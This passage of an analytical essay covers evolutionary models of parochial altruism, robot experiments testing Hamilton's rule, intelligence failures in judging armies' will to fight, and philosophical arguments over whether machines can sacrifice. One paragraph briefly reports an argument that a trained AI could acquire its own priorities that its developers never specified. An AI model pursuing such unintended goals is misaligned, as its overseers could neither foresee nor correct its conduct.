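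A parochial altruist would leave more offspring as almost any other type, even though its group would then be less likely to win. Parochial altruism survives because most wars are between groups with many parochial altruists and groups with few, so the benefits of winning go disproportionately to other parochial altruists, as Hamilton's rule requires. This happens because of the pattern of fighting, since mating within each group is random.

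Over thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6 per cent of people per generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles cite from one estimate for early humans. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer, because both reduced the differences between groups.

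Choi and Bowles showed that genes of the kind they simulated could have spread together with war, but they say nobody has found such genes. They add that teaching can readily redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders, so any conclusion about people today would have to include cultural learning.

### How much did early groups fight?

Whether the simulation describes human history depends on how many people died in fighting between groups. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, estimated the toll from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources. On average, such fighting caused about 14 per cent of deaths. Bowles then calculated the greatest cost to the individual, *c*\*, at which an altruistic trait could still spread:

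*c*\* = 2*kλ* [*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*]

Here *k* is the chance that a group faces a decisive conflict in a given generation, and *λ* is how much having more altruists improves the group's chance of surviving that conflict. *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and *n* is the number of adults in a group. *F*/(1 − *F*) takes the place of relatedness, because people in the same group share variants that their enemies are less likely to have.

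For the Murngin of northern Australia, with about 21 per cent of deaths due to war, the cost of altruism that war could have offset, *c*\*, is 0.133. For the more peaceful Anbara nearby, with under 5 per cent, it is 0.029. These costs are substantial, since without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90 to 10 per cent of a group in 150 generations. But Bowles had to assume a value for *λ*, which he says nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers. Geneticists have also since estimated lower values of *F* than earlier tests of the theory used, which reduces the cost that war could have offset.

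Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, challenged the idea that war was common among nomadic hunter-gatherers. They examined all 148 killings recorded in the earliest good descriptions of 21 such societies. Where the record was clear about who killed whom, 55 per cent of cases had one killer and one victim. Many began with sexual rivalry, revenge or quarrels over matters such as stolen honey. Disputes between groups accounted for about a third of the killings, but 38 of those 50 cases came from one society, the Tiwi of Australia. Ten of the 21 societies had no killing by more than one person.

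In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that his argument required only that some groups fought some of the time and that groups with more altruists tended to win. It had never required war to be common or to be the main form of violence. He said the relevant figure was the share of all deaths caused by conflict between groups, which Fry and Söderberg had not measured. Among the Tiwi that share was 10 per cent, below his average. Bowles also counts a killing as conflict between groups if several members of one group kill an outsider, even for a personal motive, because the motive does not affect whose genes survive.

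In his reply, he also says that recent foragers may have fought less than their ancestors because governments suppressed raiding and a stable climate gave neighbours time to establish peaceful relations. Fry and Söderberg had also left out archaeological evidence and settled hunter-gatherers, some of whom fought a great deal.

Bowles is right about what the model requires, but his archaeological data are also open to doubt. As he acknowledges, researchers may be more likely to publish signs of violence than their absence, which would make violence look more common than it was. Skeletal evidence also leads to undercounting. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars had struck bone, so many violent deaths would leave no mark on the skeleton. Even damaged bones can be ambiguous. *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* (2024) describes the 10,000-year-old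 remains at Nataruk in Kenya, which some researchers interpret as a massacre of foragers, while others attribute part of the damage to what happened to the bones after death.

Glowacki's review, *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024), finds some support for both peaceful and violent accounts of the past. Meijer (2024), in *The Origins of War*, concludes from a global survey of archaeology that relations between groups varied greatly by region and period. That variation is compatible with Choi and Bowles's two states, but it doesn't show that genes for parochial altruism moved populations between them.

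Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation implausible. They tested a cultural interpretation instead, in which conflict changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations. If this interpretation is right, people exposed to conflict should become both more altruistic towards their own group and more parochial.

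The evidence supports only parts of this prediction. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, 54 per cent of participants from a border area had recently taken part in violent conflict, against 16 per cent from the interior. The border residents were more generous to fellow Nyangatom but no more parochial. In a sample of 236 Americans, people were more parochial towards a rival group when they saw the conflict with it as intense, but no more altruistic. The same person's parochialism also varied from one rival group to another, which the original model doesn't allow. Both studies measured choices about money. The researchers didn't assign where participants lived or how intense they thought a conflict was, so the results can't establish that conflict caused the differences.

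Culture may still make Bowles's mechanism stronger. He notes that groups differ more in their customs than in their genes, so when one group defeats another, the mix of customs changes more than the mix of genes. A group that teaches its young to die for one another could spread that teaching by conquest without any gene for sacrifice, though people must already have some disposition that the teaching can act on.

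### Many motives instead of one goal

Selection could in principle have produced people who cared only about spreading their genes. Such a person would love a child only as a means of reproduction and would work out whether *rb* exceeded *c* before each sacrifice. In Yudkowsky's example, such a grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family's resources, then kill herself.

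Yudkowsky explains why real people are different. Selection acts on the results of behaviour, and for most of evolutionary history no animal could have foreseen those results. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, but it can learn to seek food that tastes good, if taste has been a reliable sign of useful calories. Selection therefore produced brains that found more immediate things rewarding, such as sweet food, sex, status, and the welfare of children and siblings. When humans later became able to plan, they used planning to get what they already wanted. Rebuilding the brain around a single goal would have been a much larger change than adding planning to existing motives, and people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries.

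Parental love is one of these motives. It helped genes to spread because the children parents loved usually carried those genes, but parents love the children themselves. A father can love an adopted child as much as a biological one and take the same risks for either. Contraception shows the same gap between a motive and its evolutionary result, because people use it to have sex without reproducing.

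The gap also helps explain how people come to die for comrades. If signs of kinship, such as growing up together or looking alike, trigger protective feelings, then imitations of those signs can trigger them too. Cultures imitate them by calling soldiers brothers and a country the motherland. The words can't change *r*, but the experiments described earlier, in which thinking about shared traits made group members feel like kin, suggest that they can change behaviour. Hamilton's rule helps explain why people have strong protective feelings, and culture influences whom they protect.

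Calling someone a brother doesn't always prevent killing. Fry and Söderberg's list of killings within local bands includes some between clan "brothers" and some between actual brothers. Yudkowsky argues about what selection could plausibly produce, but he doesn't measure any motive. His account explains why we should expect people to have several motives, but we can't use it to predict which one a soldier will follow when he has to choose between going home to his children and staying with his unit.

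*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online companion to a book about AI risk, applies similar reasoning to machines. It argues that a drive can help meet a training target without matching it, as the desire for hot meals helped humans have descendants. On this view, a trained machine could acquire motives that its developers never specified. The argument doesn't show whether self-sacrifice would be among them, and the only machines in which researchers have directly tested Hamilton's rule were much simpler.

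### Robots that gave away food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set *r*, *b* and *c* themselves, which is almost impossible with animals. They simulated groups of eight wheeled robots that searched a small arena for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot could then keep the credit for an item or divide it equally among the other seven.

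A neural network connected each robot's six sensors to three outputs, two controlling the wheels and one deciding whether to share. A separate gene set the strength of each of the network's 33 connections. The genes started at random values, so the first robots wandered and shared roughly half of the food that reached the wall by chance. After each generation, a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its credit, and the genes occasionally mixed and mutated. Waibel and colleagues repeated this for 500 generations in populations of 1,600 robots.

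The researchers controlled relatedness (*r*) by cloning. Groups of eight identical robots had an *r* of 1, groups of seven clones and one outsider had an *r* of about 0.75, and groups of eight robots drawn at random had an *r* of 0. They tested five levels of relatedness at each of five cost-to-benefit ratios, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations.

The robots evolved to share most of their food in every condition where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and almost none where it was smaller. For example, they became generous when *r* was 0.75 and *c*/*b* was 0.25, and selfish when the two values were reversed. When *r* equalled *c*/*b*, selection favoured neither behaviour. Average sharing stayed near one half, but individual populations came to differ widely by chance.

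This agreement was not guaranteed, because simple derivations of Hamilton's rule assume that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. In two conditions that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, more than 40 per cent of mutations changed foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. The rule still predicted where sharing would evolve. However, the researchers made costs and benefits additive, so the value of one robot's gift never depended on what the others did. In battle, the value of one person's act often depends on what others do. For example, two people may hold a doorway that neither could hold alone.

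*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar division in pairs of robots that could not remember earlier encounters. Robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help, while those paired with unrelated partners evolved to avoid helping and helped less often than they would have by accident.

The robots in Waibel's experiment gave up only reproductive success. They didn't eat the food, and a robot that shared an item kept working as well as one that didn't, though copies of its genes were less likely to enter the next generation. In evolutionary terms, that is the same kind of loss as dying before having children. But nothing in the robot's network represented the loss, and the robot had no goal that the loss hindered.

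Even so, nobody programmed the robots to share, and they could always have kept the food. Through selection, they developed a stable tendency to help others to their own disadvantage, although they had no nervous system, no feelings and no way to tell clones from strangers. This counts against the claim that self-sacrificing help has to come from a living body. It is much weaker evidence about devotion. The robots would presumably go on giving food away in a group of unrelated robots. This resembles the way people's protective feelings extend to comrades, but the robots would be sharing without any such feelings.

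A language model is ordinarily trained on text and reward. It doesn't compete with relatives to leave offspring, so Hamilton's rule doesn't predict what it will learn. Developers can run many copies of a finished model that are as alike as clones, but likeness alone didn't make the robots share. They evolved to share because the experimenters credited each robot with the food others gave it and used that credit to select which robots' genes to pass on. A developer could build a similar arrangement into an AI system's training, but standard training doesn't include one.

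## Why willingness to fight is hard to put into a model

Three numbers were enough to predict whether Waibel's robots would share their food, but nobody has comparable numbers for an army's willingness to fight. American intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the troops and weapons on each side in Iraq in 2014, Afghanistan in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022, but each time they misjudged how long one side would fight.

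### Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine

When American troops left Iraq in 2011, US officials judged the Iraqi army ready to secure the country. Less than three years later, a few thousand lightly armed Islamic State fighters broke four of the army's divisions and seized a third of Iraq (Connable and McNerney 2018, *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations*). James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said his analysts had reported the group's prowess and the Iraqi army's deficiencies. "What we didn't do was predict the will to fight," he told a columnist (*Intelligence chief outlines challenges*, Lawrence Journal-World). He called it "an imponderable" and said the United States had made the same mistake in Vietnam, where it underestimated the North and overestimated the South.

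Estimates of how long the Afghan government could survive shrank as the American withdrawal approached. The agencies first thought its forces could hold out for up to two years without American ground troops, then in June 2021 cut this to six to twelve months, according to the U.S. Congress' *Will to Fight Act of 2022*. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that most of the later estimates put the collapse in late autumn or early winter, and that some analysts thought Kabul might last until spring (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan*, 2021). On 8 August, analysts were still writing of weeks or perhaps months. The army and government collapsed that month in 11 days, before the last American troops had left.

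The agencies had therefore foreseen the collapse but not its speed. Milley blamed this on the loss of contact with Afghan soldiers. The United States had withdrawn its advisers from Afghan units three years earlier, and after that it could count trucks and machine guns from space but not judge leadership or will. "You cannot measure the human heart with a machine," he said. He was talking about satellites and other intelligence equipment, so we can conclude little from the remark about what AI could infer from better evidence. Milley also pointed out that 60,000 to 70,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died over twenty years and that many units fought to the end. A single estimate of Afghan soldiers' will to fight would have been wrong about those units, even if it was accurate on average.

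In Ukraine, U.S. officials made the opposite error. Senator Angus King recalled at a May 2022 hearing that they had told Congress Kyiv would fall in three or four days and the war would last two weeks (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 117-960*). Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had admitted in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment" (Associated Press, *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit*, 2022). In May he told King that intelligence analysts had never concluded that the Ukrainians lacked will, but had doubted their capacity to resist so large a force. King replied that analysts had never concluded that the Ukrainians had the will, either.

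Berrier's distinction is real but hard to apply, even after the event. Kyiv held because Ukrainians fought and because the Russian army was weaker than it looked. Berrier said analysts had missed its lack of experienced sergeants, leadership training and effective doctrine. Nobody can tell from the outcome how much Ukrainian willingness to fight and Russian weakness each contributed.

The Will to Fight Act, which Representatives Crow and Meijer introduced that July, would require the director of national intelligence to explain how the agencies measure will to fight and whether they had used that method in the three cases. The director would also have to report how far analysts had relied on American trainers' impressions, whether anyone had argued the opposite case as a test, and whether senior officials had seen dissenting opinions. The annual defence act, which President Biden signed on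 23 December 2022, required a report on assessing will to fight (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

The 2026 war on Iran involved a different judgement about will, namely how much destruction a government can bear. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) describes how the US military used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Noema, August 2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla calculates that at about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, each target got just under three minutes' thought. He argues that the bombing failed to cow Tehran, as earlier campaigns had failed in Korea and Vietnam, but acknowledges that bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999.

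After more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, the Iranian regime was still in place in June, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). That fits Arquilla's reading, but Iran may not have needed unusual will to hold out. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, Iran's strategy depended on a credible threat to shipping, which takes little military capacity to maintain. The article also reports an argument that the United States wasted the momentum of its first strikes. In any case, the AI tools were for finding and hitting targets. Even if they did this perfectly, planners might still not know how many hits would make a government give in.

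### A battle between 1,000 and 800

Some simple arithmetic shows how a forecast based on numbers and weapons can fail. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a pair of equations for combat during the First World War. Suppose that every fighter can shoot at any opponent, and that each puts opponents out of action at the same constant rate, *k*. If *A* and *B* are the numbers still fighting, then

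*dA/dt* = −*kB* and *dB/dt* = −*kA*

Each side loses people in proportion to the number of opponents shooting at it. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of fighters on the two sides, dividing one side's loss equation by the other's gives *A dA* = *B dB*, so *A*² − *B*² stays the same throughout the battle. If 1,000 fighters meet 800, the difference is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side still has √360,000 = 600 fighters.

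This happens only if the 800 keep fighting until the last of them is hit. Suppose instead that the larger side breaks after losing 10 per cent of its people and the smaller side after losing 50 per cent. When the larger side is down to 900, the smaller side has √(810,000 − 360,000), or about 671, people left. It has lost about 129 people, or 16 per cent, which is well below its 50 per cent threshold. The larger side runs, and the smaller side wins, although the plain equations predict that it will be wiped out.

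With the same weapons, the larger side can win only if it tolerates losses of about 28 per cent, the number it would take while reducing the smaller side to 400. If it breaks at 27 per cent, it loses, so an analyst who knew every rifle on the field could still get the winner wrong by misjudging the breaking point by one percentage point. Better weapons could make up for weak will, but they would have to be much better. If the larger side broke at 10 per cent, it would need weapons about two and a half times as deadly as its opponent's.

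The same arithmetic makes past battles a poor guide to will. If 800 soldiers beat 1,000, they may have been more determined or better shots. Many combinations of breaking point and firepower give the same result, so an analyst who hasn't measured one of them separately can choose a value for the other that fits whichever explanation they prefer.

Real armies don't have a fixed breaking point, and Lanchester's assumptions suit an open field better than a city. But in Vietnam, American leaders reasoned much as if the enemy had one. In its companion study of governments' will to fight, RAND (2018) describes how Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, measured progress largely by casualties and capabilities. In 1967 General William Westmoreland said that North Vietnam had reached a "crossover point" beyond which it could not sustain its losses. He had counts of the dead, but he was guessing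 how many deaths would make Hanoi stop. Ho Chi Minh had said that he would win even if he lost ten men for every one he killed. The Tet Offensive, North Vietnam's largest of the war, came a year after Westmoreland's claim.

### Simulated soldiers who run away

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, began studying will when the army asked how to assess it in allies and enemies. *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) defines will in a military unit as the disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere. Its model is a structured list of influences for an analyst to work through, and it covers units from a squad to a division. The list includes cultural influences, such as cohesion and pride in the unit, and capabilities, such as leadership and competence. It also includes equipment, since soldiers with bad rifles have less reason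 for confidence. The model doesn't produce a forecast by itself. Connable and colleagues think single-cause theories are unreliable and want analysts to consider all the influences together.

They also reviewed 62 commercial and military games and simulations. Most of the military ones left out the will to fight or included only a minor substitute. Soldiers in the commercial computer game Close Combat feel fear, get pinned down, disobey senseless orders and sometimes flee, but those in nearly all the US military's simulations do none of this. Hodges, Connable and colleagues (2019), in *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model*, quote a soldier who said the figures in one army program could face a "Shark-nado" and shed "only tears of joy".

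The RAND team then tested what happens when simulated soldiers can be afraid. They took the army's Infantry Warrior Simulation and added rules based on a psychological model that Steven Silver had written for Close Combat in the 1990s. Each soldier started with fixed traits, such as aggressiveness. Coming under fire or seeing friends hit then changed his state, depending on those traits and on his experience. The team ran the same firefights with and without these rules, for a total of 7,840 runs across several scenarios.

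Adding the rules for human behaviour changed the outcome every time. In one series of face-to-face fights, at least one soldier in ten fled, and the ratio of kills shifted because frightened soldiers were slower to fire. Hodges and colleagues estimate that leaving out human behaviour skewed results by at least 10 per cent, often by 20 or 30 per cent, and in a few cases by about 60 per cent.

These numbers measure how sensitive the simulation is to fear, but they don't show that the version with fear is closer to a real battle. Making some soldiers run will almost certainly change the result, and Hodges and colleagues themselves call the finding unsurprising. It does undermine the idea that leaving will out is the cautious choice, since leaving it out means assuming that nobody ever runs. To find out whether one soldier in ten is the right proportion, the team would need records of how real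 people performed under fire, along with measurements of their leadership, fatigue and fear. They say that few such data exist.

They were also building a more detailed version for OneSAF, the army's larger simulation. They first tried out its rules in a tabletop game about the fighting in Mosul, in which miniature soldiers could hesitate, freeze, refuse orders, look for cover, flee or surrender. When they put some of these rules into a computer prototype with nine soldiers on one side, the routines interrupted and restarted one another, and the team expected more trouble in scaling up to a brigade. Hodges and colleagues describe the general dilemma that rich models of human behaviour become too complex to run except on a tiny scale, while decision-makers don't trust simple ones. They also warn that a statement such as "Soldier #3 has 14.2 will to fight" is only a stand-in for a judgement,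 however exact it looks.

RAND's study of governments, which involved interviews with almost 70 officials and academics, classifies a government's will by how its determination changes as its prospects worsen. Will is strong if the government persists whatever happens, conditional if its determination declines slowly, and weak if it declines fast. This makes will a curve, and an observer in peacetime has seen only the part where prospects are good. The study concentrates on decisions after a war has begun and mostly leaves out insurgents, so it provides little evidence about the fighters on whom Atran based his account of devoted actors.

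### The price hidden in a sum

Economic models often score each outcome by adding up the goods it contains, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose that *M* is an amount of money in billions of dollars, and that *S* is 1 if a person's homeland keeps a certain right and 0 if it gives the right up. The score is

*U* = *w*ₘ*M* + *w*ₛ*S*

Giving up the right lowers the score by *w*ₛ points, and money makes up for the loss when *w*ₘ*M* is larger than *w*ₛ. The right has a price of *w*ₛ/*w*ₘ. If it is worth 1,000 points and a billion dollars is worth one point, the price is a trillion dollars. A modeller who thinks this misrepresents the person's convictions can raise the weight to a million points, but that only raises the price. As long as the weight is finite and more money always adds to the score at the same rate, some amount of money will outweigh the right.

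One way around this is to assume that there is a limit to how much money can be worth to a person. If no sum can be worth more than 500 points, none can buy a right worth 1,000. But in this model the person would still accept a 40 per cent risk of losing the right, an average loss of 400 points, for enough money.

Under a constraint, the person instead rules out every option in which *S* is 0 and then picks the best of the rest. Money still matters in choosing among the options that keep the right, but no amount of it can make up for losing the right. This is closer to how the moral absolutists in Ginges and Atran's experiments described themselves.

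But those experiments are hard for either model to explain. In the weighted sum above, the offer of a billion dollars a year for a century is worth 100 points, which is too little to buy the right but should still make the deal slightly less objectionable. Under the constraint, the money should make no difference, since the deal is already ruled out. Instead, the offer made absolutists angrier. To reproduce this reaction, a model has to include how people interpret an offer, for example by subtracting points when someone proposes money for a sacred value. An economist can easily write such a term, but will need to know beforehand which offers a particular people will find insulting.

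A two-level ranking can represent the absolutists' willingness to weigh one sacred value against another. The person compares options on sacred values first and uses money only to break ties. But a strict ranking implies absurd behaviour under uncertainty. If any reduction in the risk to the homeland outranks any amount of money, a believer should spend all their spare money on reducing that risk by another millionth and never buy a new coat, yet devoted people do buy coats. A modeller can let believers ignore risks below a threshold, say one in a thousand, but the modeller has to choose that threshold, and the choice will affect the forecast.

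Constraints also can't determine a choice when every option breaks one. A commander may have sworn never to surrender a town and never to abandon its civilians. If defending the town will kill the civilians, ruling out the forbidden options leaves him no options.

In war, it matters a great deal whether people hold a value as a constraint or would give it up under enough pressure. If they would give it up, enough bombing or a large enough bribe should eventually work. If it is a constraint, punishment can destroy a side's capacity to fight but won't persuade it to stop. The two cases look identical as long as people keep refusing. Someone who has turned down ten billion dollars might refuse any amount, or might accept eleven billion. The two models predict different things only when the pressure exceeds everything anyone has tried, which is often when a government wants a forecast.

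A population will also contain both absolutists and non-absolutists. Even where absolutists are a majority, a model has to account for whether the negotiators are among them, and whether the rest could make peace over the absolutists' objections.

### Too few wars and too little warning

A model of will has few cases to learn from, because invasions are rare and differ from one another. A bank, by contrast, can test a model of loan repayment on millions of borrowers. RAND's national study examines fifteen variables, among them stakes, popular support, allies, national identity and casualties. If each were either present or absent, there would be 32,768 combinations, far more than there have been wars between states. A shorter list is easier to test, and Bills (2026) concentrates on training, ideology and faith in leadership. But in Afghanistan, a list that short could have missed the effect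 of losing the foreign contractors who maintained the air force.

The well-known failures aren't enough to show how often the agencies are wrong, either. Senators hold hearings when a forecast is badly wrong, not when a government lasts about as long as analysts expected. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to collect all the forecasts, including those that drew no attention, and compare them with what happened.

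What people say about their own or others' will to fight is also unreliable. Civilians may overstate what they would endure, and the surveys of devoted actors can't rule this out. Allied officers have reasons to report that their troops are ready, and foreign trainers may not want to report that years of work have failed. Reputation can be just as misleading. A senior American leader told Connable and McNerney that "Russians never break". They replied that more than five million Soviet soldiers became prisoners in the Second World War, and that Russian mercenaries had fled American firepower in Syria earlier in 2018.

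Will also changes during a war, partly because soldiers watch each other. For their simulation, Hodges and colleagues used a standard equation for social influence:

*yᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *aᵢ* Σ *wᵢⱼyⱼ*(*t*) + (1 − *aᵢ*)*yᵢ*(1)

Here *yᵢ* is soldier *i*'s disposition to fight on a scale from 0 to 1, *yᵢ*(1) is his initial disposition, and *aᵢ* is how far he goes along with others. The weights *wᵢⱼ* show how much each comrade influences him and add up to 1. Suppose he starts at 0.8, his comrades' weighted average is 0.3, and *aᵢ* is 0.6. Their influence alone lowers his disposition to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, even if no one has fired at him.

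In this equation, people move gradually towards their neighbours, but flight can spread much faster. Suppose a unit has a hundred soldiers. One will run regardless, another will run if he sees one man run, another if he sees two, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred run. If the soldier who needed to see one man run were replaced by someone who needed to see two, only the first man would run. Yet the two units have practically the same average will, and no survey would tell them apart. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots.

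Something like this may explain why American analysts foresaw the Afghan collapse but misjudged its timing. Milley and General Frank McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, both testified that the 2020 Doha agreement, in which the United States promised to leave, had damaged Afghan forces' morale or performance. Senator James Inhofe said that many districts fell in the spring of 2021 without a shot. A soldier who expects the next district to give up has less reason to die for his own, and each surrender confirms the expectation. Early success can presumably have the opposite effect. Once Kyiv had outlasted the predicted four days, its defenders had more reason to expect that they could hold it. King thought the agencies had missed Volodymyr Zelensky's leadership as well as Ukrainians' will.

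Some evidence of willingness to fight appears only once the fighting starts. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence told Gorman and Barnes (2014) that analysts have to judge command, leadership, experience and discipline under fire, none of which anyone can know for certain "until the first shots are fired". Afterwards, signs that were ambiguous at the time look obvious. A forecast can also change the outcome. King argued that the United States could have helped Ukraine earlier with a better assessment. A government that expects an ally to fall within days has little reason to send it heavy weapons, and if the ally then falls, the forecast will seem to have been correct.

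### Can anyone assess will?

Clapper called the will to fight "imponderable", which suggests that it can't be assessed. Connable and McNerney disagree, though they accept that nobody will ever predict human behaviour precisely. They claim that analysts can understand the disposition to fight and what influences it much better, and that this would improve decisions. Atran goes further and says to look at whether people are fused with a group, which values they refuse to trade, and how they rate each side's strength of spirit.

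The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Clapper was explaining why his agencies hadn't foreseen a collapse in a particular place and month, while Connable and McNerney want to estimate a tendency. Such an estimate could be useful even without a date, since a planner who had put the chance of an Iraqi collapse at one in three could have prepared for it.

Some evidence supported such an estimate in Iraq. The military analyst Frederick Kagan told PBS that outside researchers had tracked many desertions in 2013, and that a large amnesty that year also pointed to poor morale. But he was speaking after the collapse, and he didn't say how many armies with similar desertion rates have held together. At a 2014 conference, CIA director John Brennan called will to fight one of the most difficult things to determine, according to Defense One's *NSA Says Intelligence on the Islamic State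 Could Have Been 'Stronger'* (2014). Officials there said they could see much less of the Iraqi forces once American troops left.

Connable and McNerney have a better claim to foresight about Russia. In December 2018, more than three years before the attack on Kyiv, they complained that most threat analyses assumed Russian forces had extraordinary will. But their question was about a possible war with NATO, and they didn't estimate the probability of any answer. Atran's colleagues surveyed Ukrainians shortly before the invasion but didn't use the answers to forecast how long Ukraine would hold out. Neither example shows that a method for assessing will works better than a good count of troops and weapons.

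Officials might not use even a good method for assessing will. White (2024), in *Blind Spots*, argues that the failures come mainly from how the American government is organised and projects influence abroad. Officials ask about armies' capabilities and foreign leaders' intentions, and ask less about the will of soldiers and the local population. On this view, better analysis won't prevent the next failure unless the institutions also change. After the Ukraine forecast, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, set up a working group to find better ways of assessing will, according to the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*. White would expect that effort to disappoint. But poor methods and poor organisation could both be to blame, since officials have little reason to ask a question that analysts can't answer well.

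A fair test of whether evidence about will improves forecasts would give two groups of analysts the same facts about troops, weapons and terrain, but give that evidence to only one group. Both groups would record probabilities for many units before they fought, and someone else would score the results. The extra evidence could make forecasts worse, because analysts' impressions of an army's will may be wrong. American officials overestimated the will of the Iraqi and Afghan armies, and Berrier doubted the Ukrainians partly because he thought them unready.

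## The argument that a machine has nothing to lose

An AI system could learn to forecast who will fight without being willing to give up anything itself. People who doubt that a machine could ever have that willingness often argue that it has nothing to lose. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone makes a sacrifice only if they have something at stake.
2. Only a being with a vulnerable living body, or with felt concern about what happens, has anything at stake.
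3. Machines have neither.
4. Therefore machines cannot make sacrifices.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Premise 3 can be read as a claim about today's machines or about every machine that anyone could build. The word "cannot" in the conclusion requires the claim about every possible machine, but several of the argument's best-known sources accept only the claim about today's machines.

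### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland said that computers "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on his essay "Understanding Natural Language", he thought that nobody could understand ordinary stories without a self that experience can enlarge or damage. In one of his examples, a friend's pet rat was following her around campus when a dog frightened it and it ran up her trouser leg. Any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. To choose the right one, a translator has to see that the incident was embarrassing, and Haugeland thought that only a being whose self matters to it can know what embarrassment is.

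Another of his examples, from Aesop, is about loss. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites his animals in return. When the farmer brings sweets and proposes that they call it even, the snake tells him to take them away, because he will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. Similarly, Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees grew angrier when researchers added money to a peace deal.

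Today's language models translate stories like these fluently and can explain why people find them funny or sad. That is awkward for Haugeland, who chose language as a test of machine intelligence partly because the test is so clear. A machine passes if it can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends his position by arguing that caring and being able to take responsibility make understanding possible. On that view, a model that translates perfectly without caring still doesn't understand. This may be right, but it means that how well a model handles stories, even stories about loss, is no evidence either way about whether it cares or has something to lose.

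Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, thought machines lacked a body and an upbringing. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he suggested that detached, logical thought may grow out of a more involved kind of intelligence and depend on its guidance. His evidence was that computers were very good at formal logic but poor at using language and at recognising patterns, which animals do well. AI systems have since become good at both language and pattern recognition, so this evidence no longer supports his view. His more durable claim, in *Mind Over Machine* (1986), was that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society more or less like ours. But he did not think AI was impossible in principle. If he was right, premise 3 describes how engineers have built machines so far, and a robot that grew up among people might be an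 exception.

A writer in Epoché Magazine (2023) is more hopeful, suggesting that "with enough time, we might make computers give a damn." The writer uses Haugeland's own ideas to argue that AI models could become better at heeding limits such as time and finitude.

### Bodies that keep themselves going

Haugeland and Dreyfus say that machines don't care, but explaining why living things do requires a biological account. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, trace caring to homeostasis, an organism's regulation of its own state, such as its temperature, within the limits that allow it to live. An organism with a mind experiences the state of its body as feelings, which guide it towards what keeps it alive. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that, in their view, a robot whose owners keep it powered,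 connected and at a comfortable temperature has no need to look after itself, and so no need for feelings.

Seth (2025) makes a related case about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects those predictions when they are wrong. Some of the predictions are about the inside of the body, and their purpose is mainly to control the body's state rather than to learn about it. For example, when a person stands up, their blood pressure has to rise briefly or they would faint. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation.

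The work of staying alive goes on at every level of the body, down to single cells. Seth cites a study suggesting that some of neurons' electrical spikes protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, a neuron's signalling also helps keep it alive, and an engineer could not easily copy one function without the other. A cell also continually rebuilds its own parts and the boundary around them, unlike a car factory, which does not produce itself. In this sense, living things have "skin in the game", a phrase Seth takes from other researchers.

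Seth says these arguments make consciousness in conventional computers less plausible but don't disprove it. Stewart is much more certain. He says people who love someone may put their own survival second, and they feel this through the whole body, with a racing heart and sweating palms. A machine might calculate that loving behaviour served its goals, but it could abandon that behaviour "in a single processing cycle" if the calculation changed. He compares such a machine to a psychopath who feigns empathy to win a victim's trust. He also denies that anyone could manufacture what such a machine lacks, because a nervous system has to grow from the embryo onward.

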